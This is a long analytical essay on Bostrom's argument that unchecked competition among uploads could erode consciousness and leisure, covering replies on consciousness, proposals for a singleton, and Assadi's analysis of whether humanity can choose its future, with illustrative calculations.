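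Bostrom then asked whether such a world would be worth having. People already live among entities larger than themselves, such as companies and states, and generally assume that these have no feelings beyond those of their members. When a company stops serving anyone, its owners can dissolve it without wronging it. People also attach little moral weight to units smaller than a person. A surgeon who removes a diseased part of a brain harms nobody if the patient recovers. Bostrom thought most people would value strange minds about as complex as a human one only if those minds could have conscious experiences. If none of the new entities were conscious, the society would have great wealth and technical skill but nobody to benefit from them. He thought a mind on silicon can matter as much as one in a brain, and that the disaster would be a world without the right kind of machines.

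Bostrom did not say which ability a person would have to hand over for consciousness to end. Renting a calculator or hiring an interpreter doesn't make anyone less conscious. A person who had handed over arithmetic, language and the management of her affairs might still enjoy music. For the scenario to end as he describes, competition must eventually remove whatever produces experience, and the modules that take over must not produce any of their own, separately or together.

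Liu (2019), in *Evolution "failure mode"*, compares the outsourcers with modern broiler chickens. Breeders have tried to produce featherless birds, to save on air-conditioning, and blind birds, which suffer less from crowding. There have also been designs for birds without working brains, to produce more meat. An animal can lose an ability once its surroundings supply what the ability used to provide, and chickens have become extremely numerous while losing theirs. But farmers chose these traits for their own purposes, whereas nobody in Bostrom's scenario needs to want the final result. Sotala's *Technology will destroy human nature* (2012) lists people's present inability to become mindless outsourcers among the limits that technology might remove. On this view, people have kept their minds whole partly because they had no alternative.

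### All work and no fun

In the second scenario, consciousness survives but most of the things people enjoy for their own sake disappear. Bostrom's examples included humour, love, games, art, dancing, conversation, philosophy, food, friendship and parenting. People want these things because wanting them helped their ancestors, or at least did them no great harm. He saw no reason to be confident that the same wants will be useful later. The fittest future agents might spend all their time on intense, repetitive work that improves "the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

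*Existential Risks* argues that the long history of play doesn't guarantee its survival. Play presumably evolved in humans and other primates because it was adaptive. People also came to value it, but nothing guarantees that what they value will remain adaptive. An agent who spends a tenth of her resources on an activity that is no longer adaptive is at a disadvantage against one who spends nothing on it.

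Hanson had already predicted in 1994 that uploads would give up "frills" but still rest when it made them better workers. Bostrom's scenario is more extreme because he supposed that minds of a different design might not need even that rest. He also judged the outcome more severely, calling such a world radically impoverished. He did not say that the workers would suffer, and selection might well produce workers who like their work. *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading guide to his 2014 book, notes that it isn't obvious whether emulated workers would be happy working all the time. Someone who thinks only happiness matters could therefore accept Bostrom's forecast and dispute his verdict, which depends on the view that a good life contains a variety of things worth doing for their own sake.

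### Why present comfort is a poor guide

Bostrom argued that humans are in an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning that their inherited wants do not maximize fitness in their current environment. This was his answer to the objection that both scenarios may seem remote when people have more leisure than their great-grandparents did. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, and a woman would donate eggs. Hardly anyone does this, because evolution did not give people a strong desire for descendants as such. It gave them a desire for sex and a fondness for children, which used to be enough to make them reproduce.

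Bostrom expected these wants to change if technology and society stayed as they are for long enough. People might come to desire reproduction directly, or develop an instinctive dislike of contraception. Culture could have the same effect sooner, as it has among the Hutterites. He also cited a study of twins in which Roman Catholic women had about 20 per cent higher reproductive fitness than women of other religions, and women with a university education had 35 per cent lower fitness than those with less than seven years of schooling. Bostrom (2009) later wrote that "Malthus would eventually be vindicated" in a world frozen in its present state, and noted that the Hutterites keep growing even though many members leave.

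These differences do not show how quickly preferences would change, because fertility also depends on income, law and access to contraception, which vary from one generation to the next. But they are consistent with the usual reply to critics of Hansson and Stuart's model, that selection has not yet adapted people to modern conditions.

Human biology also limits population growth but, as Hanson had noted, copying uploads would remove that limit. Bostrom thought an upload population could double in days or less, faster than any economy could grow.

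He gave no worked example, but some invented figures show how large the gap is. Suppose that uploads double in number every 30 days, and that total output doubles every year, which is far faster than national economies normally grow. A year contains just over twelve doublings of 30 days, so the population grows about 4,600-fold while output only doubles:

income per head after one year = 2 / 2^(365/30) ≈ 1/2,300 of its starting level.

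In practice, average income would stop falling earlier, because each copy needs a computer and the energy to run it. If average income starts at 100 times the cost of running an upload, it falls to that cost after about seven months. This would happen even if not everyone took part. If only one upload in a thousand makes copies at this rate, and the copies do the same, they outnumber everybody else after ten doublings, or 300 days.

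Bostrom considered two ways a society might try to escape the Malthusian condition, in which average income is near subsistence. A government could guarantee every upload a minimum income, but it would soon go bankrupt if it also allowed unlimited copying. Or people could colonize space, but even expansion at the speed of light cannot keep pace for long with steady population growth, as Newman and Sagan had also found. Without limits on reproduction, average income would still end up near subsistence.

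Poverty matters to the argument because it removes the surplus that supports leisure. A rich society can support people who work half the week and paint the other half, even if selection is slowly reducing their share of the population. When income barely covers the cost of staying alive, an agent who spends a tenth of it on painting can't pay for the computer she runs on. *Existential Risks* adds another reason to expect rapid change. Uploads and artificial minds that can foresee which traits will win may alter themselves at once, before competitors replace them.

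Bostrom said explicitly that his argument assumes no legal or social limits on copying. Hanson's 1994 argument has the same condition, and both arguments depend heavily on it.

### Two ways of losing

Bostrom used the term eudaemonic agents, from the Greek word for flourishing, for those who keep consciousness and do some things for their own sake. He distinguished two senses in which fitter rivals might "outcompete" such agents. The rivals might take the resources these agents live on until no eudaemonic agents remain. Or the eudaemonic agents might survive in undiminished numbers while their share of the population and of the world's wealth shrinks towards nothing.

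Another invented example shows how both can come from the same small advantage. Out of a billion uploads, one million (0.1 per cent) belong to a type that gives up all its hobbies, and this type grows 1 per cent faster than the rest in every copying cycle. At the start there is one of them for every 999 eudaemonic uploads. That ratio is multiplied by 1.01 in each cycle, so the two types are equal in number after n cycles, where

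1.01ⁿ = 999, which gives n = ln 999 / ln 1.01 ≈ 694.

With one cycle a week, this takes about 13 years. In a species with 25-year generations, the same advantage would take more than 17,000 years to have the same effect. The table compares a world that has room for everyone to one that can never support more than a billion minds.

| Copying cycles | Years, at one cycle a week | Eudaemonic share | Eudaemonic uploads if there is room for all | Eudaemonic uploads if the total stays at 1 billion |
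|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.9% | 999 million | 999 million |
| 694 | 13 | 50% | 999 million | 500 million |
| 1,388 | 27 | 0.1% | 999 million | 1 million |
| 2,777 | 53 | one in a billion | 999 million | 1 |

The eudaemonic uploads' share of the population falls at the same speed whether the population can grow or its total is fixed. If there is room for everyone, none of them loses anything, but after 53 years they live among a billion billion other minds. They are practically extinct by then if the total is fixed.

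The forecast requires the advantage to last for hundreds of cycles and copies to inherit it. If the advantage were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the two types would take 132 years to draw level. If hobbies became an advantage once few people had them, perhaps because customers would pay well for rare skills, the decline could stop and leave a stable minority with hobbies. Bostrom's scenarios assume that no such niche exists.

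Property rights largely determine which column of the table applies. *Existential Risks* says that if some authority enforced these rights almost perfectly, even over cosmic distances, the hobbyists would lose only in the relative sense. Bostrom thought such enforcement would be hard to achieve. Without it, he expected the more efficient type to drive the hobbyists out altogether.

In 2002 Bostrom wrote that the milder outcome, a shrinking share for eudaemonic agents, might or might not amount to an existential disaster, depending on how much potential it wasted. By 2004 he wrote that it "would still be a disaster", because the fitness-maximizers, which he compared to a fire, would consume space, sunlight and matter that eudaemonic agents could have put to better use. Eudaemonic agents might settle some new territory, but Bostrom cited Hanson's colonization model to argue that more efficient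 competitors would usually get there first.

The later judgement depends on an assumption about value that the earlier wording left open. Life may be as good as ever for the 999 million uploads in the fourth column. Their situation is a disaster only compared with a future in which beings like them had filled the rest of the universe, and only for someone who thinks that many more good lives would make the world much better. Someone who cares mainly that good lives continue might find the milder outcome acceptable.

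### Whether play could survive as a signal

Some of the behaviour that Bostrom feared would be selected away has already survived a very long period of competition. People danced, joked and decorated themselves in the Pleistocene, when their wants presumably suited their environment much better than they do now. A mismatch between wants and environment therefore cannot explain these habits.

Biologists' explanation of wasteful displays might offer some hope. An animal often needs to show qualities that others cannot observe directly, such as health, strength or good allies. A wasteful display is a reliable sign of health because only a healthy animal can sustain it. A sick peacock, for example, could not grow a large tail and survive, so peahens that prefer large tails tend to get healthy mates. Humans may make jokes and music for similar reasons. Bostrom quoted an unpublished paper by Eric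 Kansa that extends the idea to contests for prestige between nations, including the Moon landings. If advanced minds also have to prove their qualities to one another, play might survive as a way to do so, and perhaps consciousness might too.

Bostrom thought this possible but gave three reasons for doubt. First, many of nature's extravagant displays serve to attract mates, whereas uploads would reproduce by copying. Second, advanced minds may have easier ways to prove themselves. A bank deciding on a loan already relies more on account statements than on the applicant's watch, and in future an auditor might inspect a mind directly and certify what it found. Third, a display can require sacrifice without having any value in itself. In the potlatch ceremonies of the American Northwest, Kwakiutl chiefs competed by publicly destroying their own wealth, and young men in gangs prove their courage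 by fighting. Even if signalling continues, its future forms might be as appealing as a nightingale's song or as unappealing as a toad's croak.

The point about mating is the weakest of these, since it does not apply to the contests between nations in Kansa's own account, or to any other display that rivals and allies use to judge each other. The auditor is a stronger reply, though it depends on minds being willing to let an outsider inspect them, and an agent with secrets or plans to protect might prefer to put on a display. Still, Bostrom needs to show only that nobody can count on signalling to preserve play, and his reasons are enough for that.

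Consciousness makes a poor signal because a signal works only if others can detect it, and philosophers have argued for decades about whether anyone could tell a conscious being from a perfect imitation.

### Whether a competent mind needs consciousness

Everything distinctive about the first scenario depends on the claim that a system can be highly capable without being conscious, which Bostrom did not defend at length. *A Human-centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty* (2025) explains the philosopher Ned Block's distinction between two common meanings of "conscious" in this debate. Access consciousness means that information is available to a system for reasoning and for controlling what it does. Phenomenal consciousness is subjective experience, such as the way pain feels. A successful network of modules would surely have something like access consciousness,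 since its parts have to use one another's results, but Bostrom's scenario requires that it could lack phenomenal consciousness.

The philosopher Owen Flanagan had named this idea conscious inessentialism. In *Zombies and the Function of Consciousness* (1995), he and Thomas Polger defined it as the view that any intelligent activity people perform consciously could, in principle, be performed without consciousness. They defended it using zombies, which in philosophy are imaginary creatures that behave exactly like people but experience nothing.

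Their opponent was Todd Moody, who had described a planet of zombies. Moody accepted that a zombie raised among humans could learn to talk about dreams and pain. But he argued that an isolated population of zombies would never invent such words, because they would have nothing to apply them to. Human visitors could therefore tell that the inhabitants were zombies. If Moody was right, consciousness affects what a community does, and some abilities may depend on it.

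Flanagan and Polger replied with stories about how the words might arise. Zombies would notice that their neighbours sometimes walk into trees, and might use "seeing" to mean having one's light sensors pointed the right way. If a zombie's speech centre stayed active while it recharged at night, the odd stories it told in the morning might be called "dreams". A thoughtful zombie might wonder whether other zombies' brains worked like its own. Flanagan and Polger granted that such a history is extremely unlikely, but they only needed it to be possible, and they concluded that neither logic nor the known laws of nature exclude it.

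That conclusion supports Bostrom less than it may seem to, because competition favours the minds that do the most with the fewest resources, and a mind can be possible in principle without being one of them. If consciousness does useful work that any other mechanism would need more resources to do, selection will preserve it. If it uses up resources and contributes nothing, selection will tend to remove it. If it is a by-product of some useful mechanism and uses no extra resources, it will last exactly as long as that mechanism does. Flanagan had made a related point in the passage that introduced the idea: consciousness might be inessential to intelligent life in general but essential to the human kind. He and Polger also thought that nobody had a good theory of why consciousness evolved, which means that nobody could say which of these cases holds.

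Functionalists deny that zombies are possible, because they hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in producing thought and behaviour. *Function and Phenomenology* recommends the hypothesis that experience is a set of functions that carry information and control behaviour. If so, a system that performed all of them would be conscious by definition, and competition could not remove the experience while leaving the functions in place. Block challenged this view in 1978 by imagining a large number of people who each take over the role of one neuron in a brain. Together they might work just as the brain did, yet many people find it hard to believe that the group as a whole would feel anything. *Against Coercion* (2026) describes the dispute as still highly contested. Critics such as David Chalmers hold that even a complete functional description would leave experience out.

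Even if functionalism is true, it does not rule out the first scenario. Uploads who outsource their thinking change the organization of the human brain as well as its material, breaking it up and rebuilding it for efficiency. A functionalist can predict that an exact copy of a person would be conscious and still be unsure about a network of rented modules, because the network may not perform the particular functions that constitute experience. To rule out the scenario, functionalists would have to identify those functions and show that efficient minds need them.

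Some philosophers and scientists believe that consciousness depends on the biology of neurons. Bostrom assumed they are wrong, since his uploads start out conscious. If they are right, the loss he feared would come sooner and without any outsourcing, because even the first generation of uploads would not be conscious.

In a July 2025 talk, *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic, called it an open question whether consciousness is fragile or robust under extreme competition. He pointed out that the winners would have to be very intelligent, because they would need to build excellent spaceships. Consciousness might come with any mind that can reflect on itself and keep a basic model of itself and its surroundings. If so, even a world full of agents that care only about growth would contain plenty of conscious experience.

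Carlsmith gave arguments on both sides in *Consciousness and Competition*, an interview that the research organization Forethought published in November 2025. He said artificial minds face many of the problems that human brains evolved to solve, and that he would expect them to develop detailed models of themselves. If human consciousness is closely connected to such a model, artificial minds may have it too. He also argued that consciousness must have physical effects, because people would not talk about it if it had no influence on their speech. Something with effects can be useful, so selection might preserve it.

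Against this, Bostrom compared people who build minds to people who build a flying machine without understanding flight. They might give it wings and even make it flap, but if they don't know which features matter, it will probably stay on the ground. Human consciousness may be only one of several solutions to the problems that brains face, and artificial minds may use another. Consciousness could also be what biologists call a spandrel, a by-product with no use of its own. In either case, a highly capable mind might lack it.

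Self-models do seem to be useful. *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?* (2025) describes artificial agents built to follow two leading theories of consciousness. Some have a global workspace, which broadcasts selected information to the whole system. Others have a self-model, a compressed representation of their own state that guides their behaviour. The agents with self-models coped especially well when the experimenters added random noise to their internal signals, while a workspace without a monitor amplified the noise along with everything else. This gives some reason to expect competition to preserve self-models. Yet the paper states that none of these agents are conscious. If that is correct, a system can have a useful self-model and feel nothing. The experiments cannot establish that the agents lack consciousness, because they measured performance and there is no agreed way to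 measure experience.

Theorists still disagree about whether advanced intelligence requires consciousness. *On the evolutionary cognitive pressure for experiential awareness* (2025) sides with Bostrom, arguing that living things need awareness of their current experience because of the way they evolved, and that engineers could build systems of any degree of intelligence without it. *Systems Explaining Systems* (January 2026) argues instead that consciousness arises when a system learns to represent the causes at work in other systems and in itself, so it comes with sufficiently advanced intelligence. But the paper also defines consciousness as an understanding of one's own actions and internal states. A sceptic can agree that every advanced mind would have that understanding and still ask whether any of them would feel pain.

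Evidence from animals doesn't decide between these positions. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) treats consciousness and intelligence as independent in principle, but suggests that rich experience and general cognitive ability may broadly go together in living things. The same features of a mind may produce both, or evolution may have happened to produce both in the same animals. Only the first explanation would protect consciousness in a mind that competition had redesigned. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, lists the idea that enough intelligence brings consciousness by default as one consideration in favour of conscious computers. Against them, it lists doubts about whether computation can produce experience at all.

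Experiments that put agents under selection pressure might eventually help. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) proposes placing artificial agents without built-in self-awareness in increasingly complex environments to see whether they begin to use signals that refer to their own states. If demanding environments reliably produced such signals, that would be evidence that competition favours self-reference, though whether self-reference involves any feeling would remain in dispute.

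In Bostrom's outsourcing scenario, the abilities of one mind are split among many separate modules. An executive module that manages a client's affairs needs a detailed model of the client but may need hardly any model of itself, and an arithmetic module needs neither. Dividing up the work could therefore eliminate self-models from most of the economy, even if every independent agent would need one. However, the network as a whole might be conscious. In *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (2025), Stephen Fitz supposes that consciousness emerges in groups of learning systems that align their predictions by communicating. Modules that constantly exchange results could form such a group, in which case Bostrom's comparison with unfeeling companies would be misleading. Fitz presents his hypothesis as a research programme that has yet to be tested.

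## 2004 to 2023: whether only a single world authority could stop it

In the second half of *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom asked what people could do if competition would by default eliminate consciousness or play. He concluded that only a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the top level, could prevent this loss.

Bostrom began by rejecting two reasons for doing nothing. The first was that fitter agents deserve to inherit the world. He answered that a pathogen that killed every mammal would have proved fitter, but its victory would not be good. The second was that the theory of evolution makes the outcome inevitable. He replied that no fundamental principle stops people from learning to steer their own evolution, but they would have to do it together. If only some chose a life with music and friendship, those who cared only about multiplying would still take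 over.

The only remaining options were to stop fitness-maximizing agents from appearing or to change the conditions so that such agents were no longer the fittest.

### Why prevention fails

Copying errors are the easier part of the problem. An upload could compare a copy with the original several times before running it. Engineers could encrypt the control system of a self-copying machine so that almost any random change would destroy it, and biological parents could screen embryos for unwanted mutations. Bostrom expected advanced societies to reduce such errors to almost nothing.

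But new types can arise even if every copy is perfect. Uploads who combine modules from different minds, or add new abilities to their own, may create something that behaves in ways nobody predicted. Ordinary growth and new ideas also change people. To rule out all of this, a society might have to ban personal experiments, enhancement and any reorganization of its institutions. Bostrom thought such a "fossilized world" would be undesirable in itself. In a footnote he suggested a milder protection he called a safety pact. Before changing herself, an upload could give a trusted copy the authority to undo the change if the copy judged that she would not have approved of it beforehand.

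People already alive are a further obstacle. Bostrom was sure that some of them would, as uploads, copy themselves many times and happily give up leisure if it helped them multiply. He saw no practical and ethical way to remove such people.

Prevention would also gain little time. In the earlier example, the uploads without hobbies became as numerous as the rest after 13 years. Screening that cut their starting share a millionfold, from one in a thousand to one in a billion, would have delayed this only to 40 years, because their ratio to the rest grows exponentially. Bostrom therefore saw only a supporting role for prevention, for instance through laws against building powerful AI systems with goals hostile to human values.

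### Changing what is fit

Laws, institutions and other people's attitudes affect who prospers, so the same trait can spread in one society and die out in another. Bostrom thought it misleading to describe intervention as helping the weak, because the rules of a society partly determine who is weak.

He wanted to maximize the total resources that eudaemonic agents hold, or at least keep that total from falling to zero. He did not want to eliminate fitness-maximizers everywhere, because robots that own property but feel nothing might add so much to total wealth that eudaemonic agents end up with more resources despite holding a smaller share.

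A government could ban outsourcing, but in Bostrom's scenario that would rule out the most efficient way to do many tasks. He preferred to tax outsourcing and subsidize minds that keep their own abilities, so that agents would still outsource the tasks where they gain most from it. A government could also restrict what non-eudaemonic entities may own and prohibit the most dangerous types.

To illustrate the tax, suppose outsourcers and hobbyists each hold half of a society's wealth, and the outsourcers' wealth grows at 5 per cent a year while the hobbyists' grows at 4 per cent. Without the tax, the hobbyists' share falls to 28 per cent after a century and to less than 1 per cent after five centuries. If the government takes 0.5 per cent of the outsourcers' wealth each year and gives it to the hobbyists, both groups' wealth grows at 4.5 per cent and the shares stay equal for as long as the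 policy lasts.

### Why a free market might not be enough

Bostrom gave three reasons to doubt that the market would protect eudaemonic agents. An economist might otherwise see no need for a subsidy, since people who value eudaemonic lives can spend their own money on living them, and governments do not normally tax investment to make people enjoy themselves more.

Property rights may be imperfect, so powerful non-eudaemonic agents might seize what others own or persuade governments to pass laws in their favour. Eudaemonic agents could steal too, but Bostrom expected them to lose more than they gained because they would be less productive. Even perfect enforcement of existing rights would leave the unclaimed resources of space to whoever arrived first.

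Values may also drift. Suppose that eudaemonic agents are safe from theft, but each year 1 per cent of them lose interest in everything except growth, and nobody changes in the other direction. After a century, only 37 per cent of the original group would still be eudaemonic. Without reproduction, their numbers would hold steady only if as many agents took up eudaemonic values each year as lost them.

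The survival of eudaemonic agents into the distant future may be a public good, which benefits everyone who cares about it whether or not they paid. Suppose a million people would each be willing to pay $100 to secure it, and it would cost only $10 each. One person's $10 secures about a millionth of the result, which is worth a hundredth of a cent to that person. If everyone reasons this way, nobody pays, even though a compulsory fund would have left them all better off.

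This argument is narrower than the other two. People who like music will buy instruments for their own pleasure, and the market supplies those well. It undersupplies only the assurance that somebody will still be playing music in a million years. The argument about drift is the biggest problem for Bostrom's own proposal, because the values of the people or machines running a world authority could drift too.

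### Selection between societies

A single country could adopt the tax and subsidy, but Bostrom argued that selection would then operate between countries. Take the taxed society from the example, which grows at 4.5 per cent a year, and a rival of the same initial size that consists entirely of outsourcers and grows at 5 per cent. After a century, the ratio of their sizes is

(1.05 / 1.045)^100 ≈ 1.6.

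The rival is then 1.6 times as large, and after about 480 years it is ten times as large. Uploads could reproduce very quickly, so the gap might open much sooner. Bostrom added that a society that foresaw this might abandon its policy before any rival overtook it.

The calculation shows that the taxed society falls behind, but not that it dies out. Its wealth still grows about eightyfold in that first century. It loses what it has only if the rival can turn greater size into conquest, threats or political influence. Otherwise, only its share of the total shrinks. Bostrom wrote that a local power would "ensure its own eventual demise", which requires an actual loss and not just a smaller share. His argument also assumes that eudaemonic policies slow growth. He allowed that they would not do so in a country whose citizens worked better because they had friends and holidays.

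### What counts as a singleton

A world authority could sustain the policy because it would have no rivals to overtake it. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, wrote that such an authority must be able to prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and must effectively control the main features of its territory, including taxation and the allocation of land. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach.

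The term "singleton" covers more than world government. A singleton could be a democratic republic, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of leading powers or a superintelligent machine that those living under it hardly notice. It could also have no central office. If all advanced cultures came to share the same values, Bostrom would count them as one agency. He would count a moral code whose followers favor one another in the same way. Once enough agents follow the code and can detect violations, outsiders gain by joining, and it may spread to everyone.

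Bostrom grouped these forms together because they can all solve global coordination problems. But if almost any arrangement that coordinates the whole world counts as a singleton, then "only a singleton could control evolution" comes close to saying that global control requires global coordination. Someone who proposes a durable treaty among all major powers as an alternative may be describing a singleton. To refute Bostrom, a critic needs a case in which eudaemonic agents survive without any worldwide coordination.

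Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form. He pointed to the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers through city-states to nations and international organizations. Surveillance and reliable lie detection might help one form, while cryptography might make central control harder. A country or group might gain such a lead in artificial intelligence or molecular manufacturing that nobody could catch up. A catastrophe might also persuade states to unite, as the world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

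A singleton spread across the stars would have to enforce its laws over enormous distances. Bostrom proposed giving every colonist a basic desire to obey those laws and to pass that desire on to any descendants. The singleton could delay colonization until it knew how to do this reliably. This proposal is in tension with his case against prevention, which relied on the difficulty of predicting how minds will change. He might answer that preserving one desire is easier than preserving everything that makes a life worth living, but the proposal still requires minds to be more predictable than he had assumed earlier.

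### War and permanent alliances

Bostrom also considered what would happen if nobody created a singleton and agents fought over resources. The analogy with plants and animals suggests that the less efficient type should eventually die out. But intelligent agents can form alliances, and he saw no reason to expect all the eudaemonic agents to be on one side and all their rivals on the other.

Future agents might also be able to commit themselves permanently to an alliance. People change allegiance when it suits them, but an upload might let others scan her mind and alter her motives so that she could never betray her allies. At the start of a war, several coalitions would bargain for members, and some eudaemonic agents might obtain favourable terms from the side that went on to win. They would then be safe permanently, because nobody in the winning coalition could go back on the deal.

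Less efficient agents could therefore survive by forming a permanent alliance and winning a war. But that alliance would itself be a singleton, or single world authority, so the claim that only a singleton could stop the erosion would still hold. To remain stable, the alliance would still have to regulate its members' evolution. Bostrom called this path a costly and risky detour, because creating a singleton directly could have the same result without the war.

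### The risk of lasting oppression

At the end of his 2004 paper, Bostrom conceded that a singleton might increase other risks, including that of a permanent, global oppressive regime. He therefore left open whether anyone should promote a singleton now. The following year he explained that when a single state goes wrong, its neighbours may overtake it or invade it, its people may leave, and its reformers can point to better societies abroad. A bad singleton would face none of these checks, and with good enough surveillance and mind control it might never fall.

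The economist Bryan Caplan made a related argument about succession on Econlib (2005). He wrote that to outlast its founders, a totalitarian state must train new leaders, but while free countries exist it has to expose those leaders to foreign influences or fall behind. A world government would have no rivals, so he called movement towards one the great political danger.

Hanson objected on different grounds. In *Will World Government Rot?* (2021), he noted that many kinds of systems decay over time and suggested that global governance might spread this decay worldwide. Competition now replaces failing organizations with better ones, but a world government would have no competitors to replace it. In another post, *Beware Competent World Govt*, he wrote that he had overlooked the most worrying case, a government that works well but has bad values.

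The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky defended the idea of a singleton against Hanson in *Singletons Rule OK* (2008). He argued that people could create a singleton that does nothing terrible, and that this might be better than a world of many agents who can protect themselves only by constant defence and deterrence. One reader commented that the two also seemed to disagree about ethics, with Hanson seeming to care about total satisfaction, which a crowded, competitive universe might increase, and Yudkowsky more about the average.

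Whether a singleton is worth the risk of permanent tyranny depends on how likely the evolutionary disaster is. If competition would probably leave most good lives intact, tyranny is the greater danger. Someone who expects competition to eliminate consciousness has much more reason to accept the risk of tyranny. Carlsmith later discussed the same trade-off between control and competition.

### Agriculture as a future that nobody chose

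In 2023 *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, by Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined the conditions under which people could avoid such futures. Assadi defined an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. This definition excludes compromises that leave everyone slightly dissatisfied and competition that people set up on purpose, such as elections.

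Assadi's historical example is the rise of agriculture. Farming produces more food from a given area than hunting and gathering, so farming societies could support larger populations. As they grew, they fought their neighbours for land and tended to win. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Early farmers were more malnourished and suffered more disease, and the writer Jared Diamond called the change the worst mistake in human history. Assadi replied that it was not really a mistake, because nobody had chosen it.

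The example supports the claim that competition can reshape human life without anyone's consent. It does not show that such a change is permanent, since industrialization later made most farmers' descendants far richer. Assadi answers that technological progress may one day stop. The practices dominant at that point could then remain so indefinitely, because no further revolution would displace them. Competition might also change what people value, so that those who later had the chance to choose would no longer want what their ancestors wanted.

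Assadi was more cautious about the history in a podcast interview, *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, on Hear This Idea. He called the account a plausible big picture, but noted that no memoirs survive in which early farmers explain what they would have preferred.

Competition seems weaker today. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which Assadi thought probably makes them poorer. He suggested that such policies survive partly because technology changes too fast for selection to eliminate them. If technological change slows, countries with costly policies might have time to fall behind.

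### Three ways to escape competition

Assadi argued that any one of three conditions could prevent an evolutionary future, although none would guarantee it:

- A world government could ban practices that are advantageous but unwanted.
- Strong multilateral coordination could let separate powers agree to avoid those practices.
- A strong defensive advantage could let each group ignore its competitors.

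One reason to expect a world government is the trend that Bostrom had noted, though Assadi countered that no state has ever ruled the whole world. States might gradually give an international body the power to use force, or a new ideology might unite them, much as Islam united the Middle East and North Africa, which few people in the year 600 could have expected. One country might also conquer the rest. The Industrial Revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 per cent to about 15 per cent, and a similar jump could make a country that already produces 15 per cent dominant. But several countries might speed up together, and nuclear weapons can protect a poor country from a rich one. A world government might also dissolve, or competition might return among the groups inside it.

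For multilateral coordination, Assadi drew on the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied communities that manage shared resources without a state forcing them to. In the 1970s, fishers at Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided the water into numbered locations. Each fisher drew a location by lot and moved to the next one each day. The system needed no police force, because a fisher who found someone else in his location had a strong reason to complain. States have also cooperated without a world government, for example to restrict chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer.

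Other bargains are harder, even between rational parties. If two countries agree that one has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, they could avoid fighting by having the weaker one hand over 60 per cent of the disputed territory. But the territory would strengthen the other country, and nothing would stop it from demanding the rest. The need for secrecy can also make bargaining harder. The United States might want to prove it could retaliate after a nuclear attack, but the proof could reveal where its weapons are.

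Technology might help with both problems. Countries could deposit money that they would lose if they broke a treaty, use reliable lie detectors, or jointly build robots to enforce an agreement. The robots would be safe only if no country could secretly sabotage them, which is hard to ensure. Assadi gave the example of a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote software for checking that countries were dismantling real nuclear warheads. The code had to accept fakes but look legitimate to expert readers, and the winning program accepted an object with very little fissile material. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to cooperate easily by reading one another's code. Assadi doubted this, because systems descended from today's neural networks might understand their own workings as poorly as people understand their brains.

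He also considered whether wealth would make agreement easier. A person with $1,000 may risk her life to double it, but a person with a billion dollars has little to gain from a second billion. This holds only while people value extra wealth less as they grow richer, and Assadi noted that this feature of human psychology could change. Bostrom's fitness-maximizers lack it, since they can turn every additional resource into more copies. Growing wealth may therefore make peace easier among people as they are now but do little to restrain the agents Bostrom feared.

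A **strong defensive advantage** is the one condition that requires no coordination, so it is the best test of Bostrom's claim that only a single world authority could stop the erosion. Before farmers had ships that could reach them, hunter-gatherers on remote islands such as the Andamans could keep their way of life, however inefficient. Similarly, a eudaemonic society that nobody could attack would not need to match its rivals' growth. It might also compete hard until it was safe, then live as it liked.

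It is unclear whether space will offer such safety. Defenders might see an attack coming from a long way off, but a small, fast projectile can badly damage a planet and can come from any direction. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will put distant groups of galaxies permanently out of one another's reach, which would end competition between the groups but not within them.

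A defensive advantage also doesn't protect territory that nobody owns yet. Settlers in Hanson's model are already safe from eviction, yet the fastest still take the frontier. Assadi accepted in the interview that even if violence were impossible, selection could favour those most eager to grab new territory, though he added that eagerness might make little difference to how much they got. If it does make a large difference, a defensive advantage would let eudaemonic agents keep their homes but leave them a shrinking share of everything else. Bostrom's claim that only a single world authority could stop the erosion is therefore too strong if it is about survival, but more plausible if it is about who gets the rest of the universe.

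### A lower bound on the probability

If an evolutionary future is unavoidable when all three conditions are absent, it must be at least as probable as their joint absence. Assadi therefore proposed multiplying three probabilities:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

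With invented values of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.7, the lower bound is 29 per cent. The true probability could be higher, because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. These figures assume that humanity does not go extinct or lose power to uncontrolled AI systems first. If there is a 20 per cent chance that either happens, the bound falls to about 24 per cent.

Assadi did not endorse any figure in the paper. In the interview, he multiplied his own probabilities and got a lower bound of roughly one tenth, but called the exercise "kind of goofy". He also said that anyone who does the calculation should specify that the evolutionary future is irreversible, because people might otherwise escape it later.

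The method is most useful for showing what a sceptic has to believe. Someone who gives each condition an even chance, assuming the earlier ones fail, gets a bound of 12.5 per cent. To get below 1 per cent, she must give each a chance of nearly 80 per cent. The conditional probabilities need care because the same facts can affect several of them. If states fail to form a world government because they distrust one another, a lasting treaty is also less likely. But they may also fail because no state can conquer another, which would make a strong defensive advantage more likely.

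The bound also relies on a step that Assadi's definition does not quite support. Without any of the three conditions, people cannot deliberately choose the future, but competition might still produce one they would have chosen. He acknowledged this in the interview and said he was mainly interested in whether choice is possible. Strictly speaking, the calculation therefore gives a lower bound on the probability that nobody can choose.

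The calculation also does not show that the result would be bad. The governance researcher Allan Dafoe coined the term "value erosion" for the possibility that competition permanently destroys much of the future's potential. Assadi thought this plausible because fitness and goodness are different properties, and the best possible future may be vastly better than a merely good one. In the interview, he guessed that an evolutionary future would probably be better than nothing.

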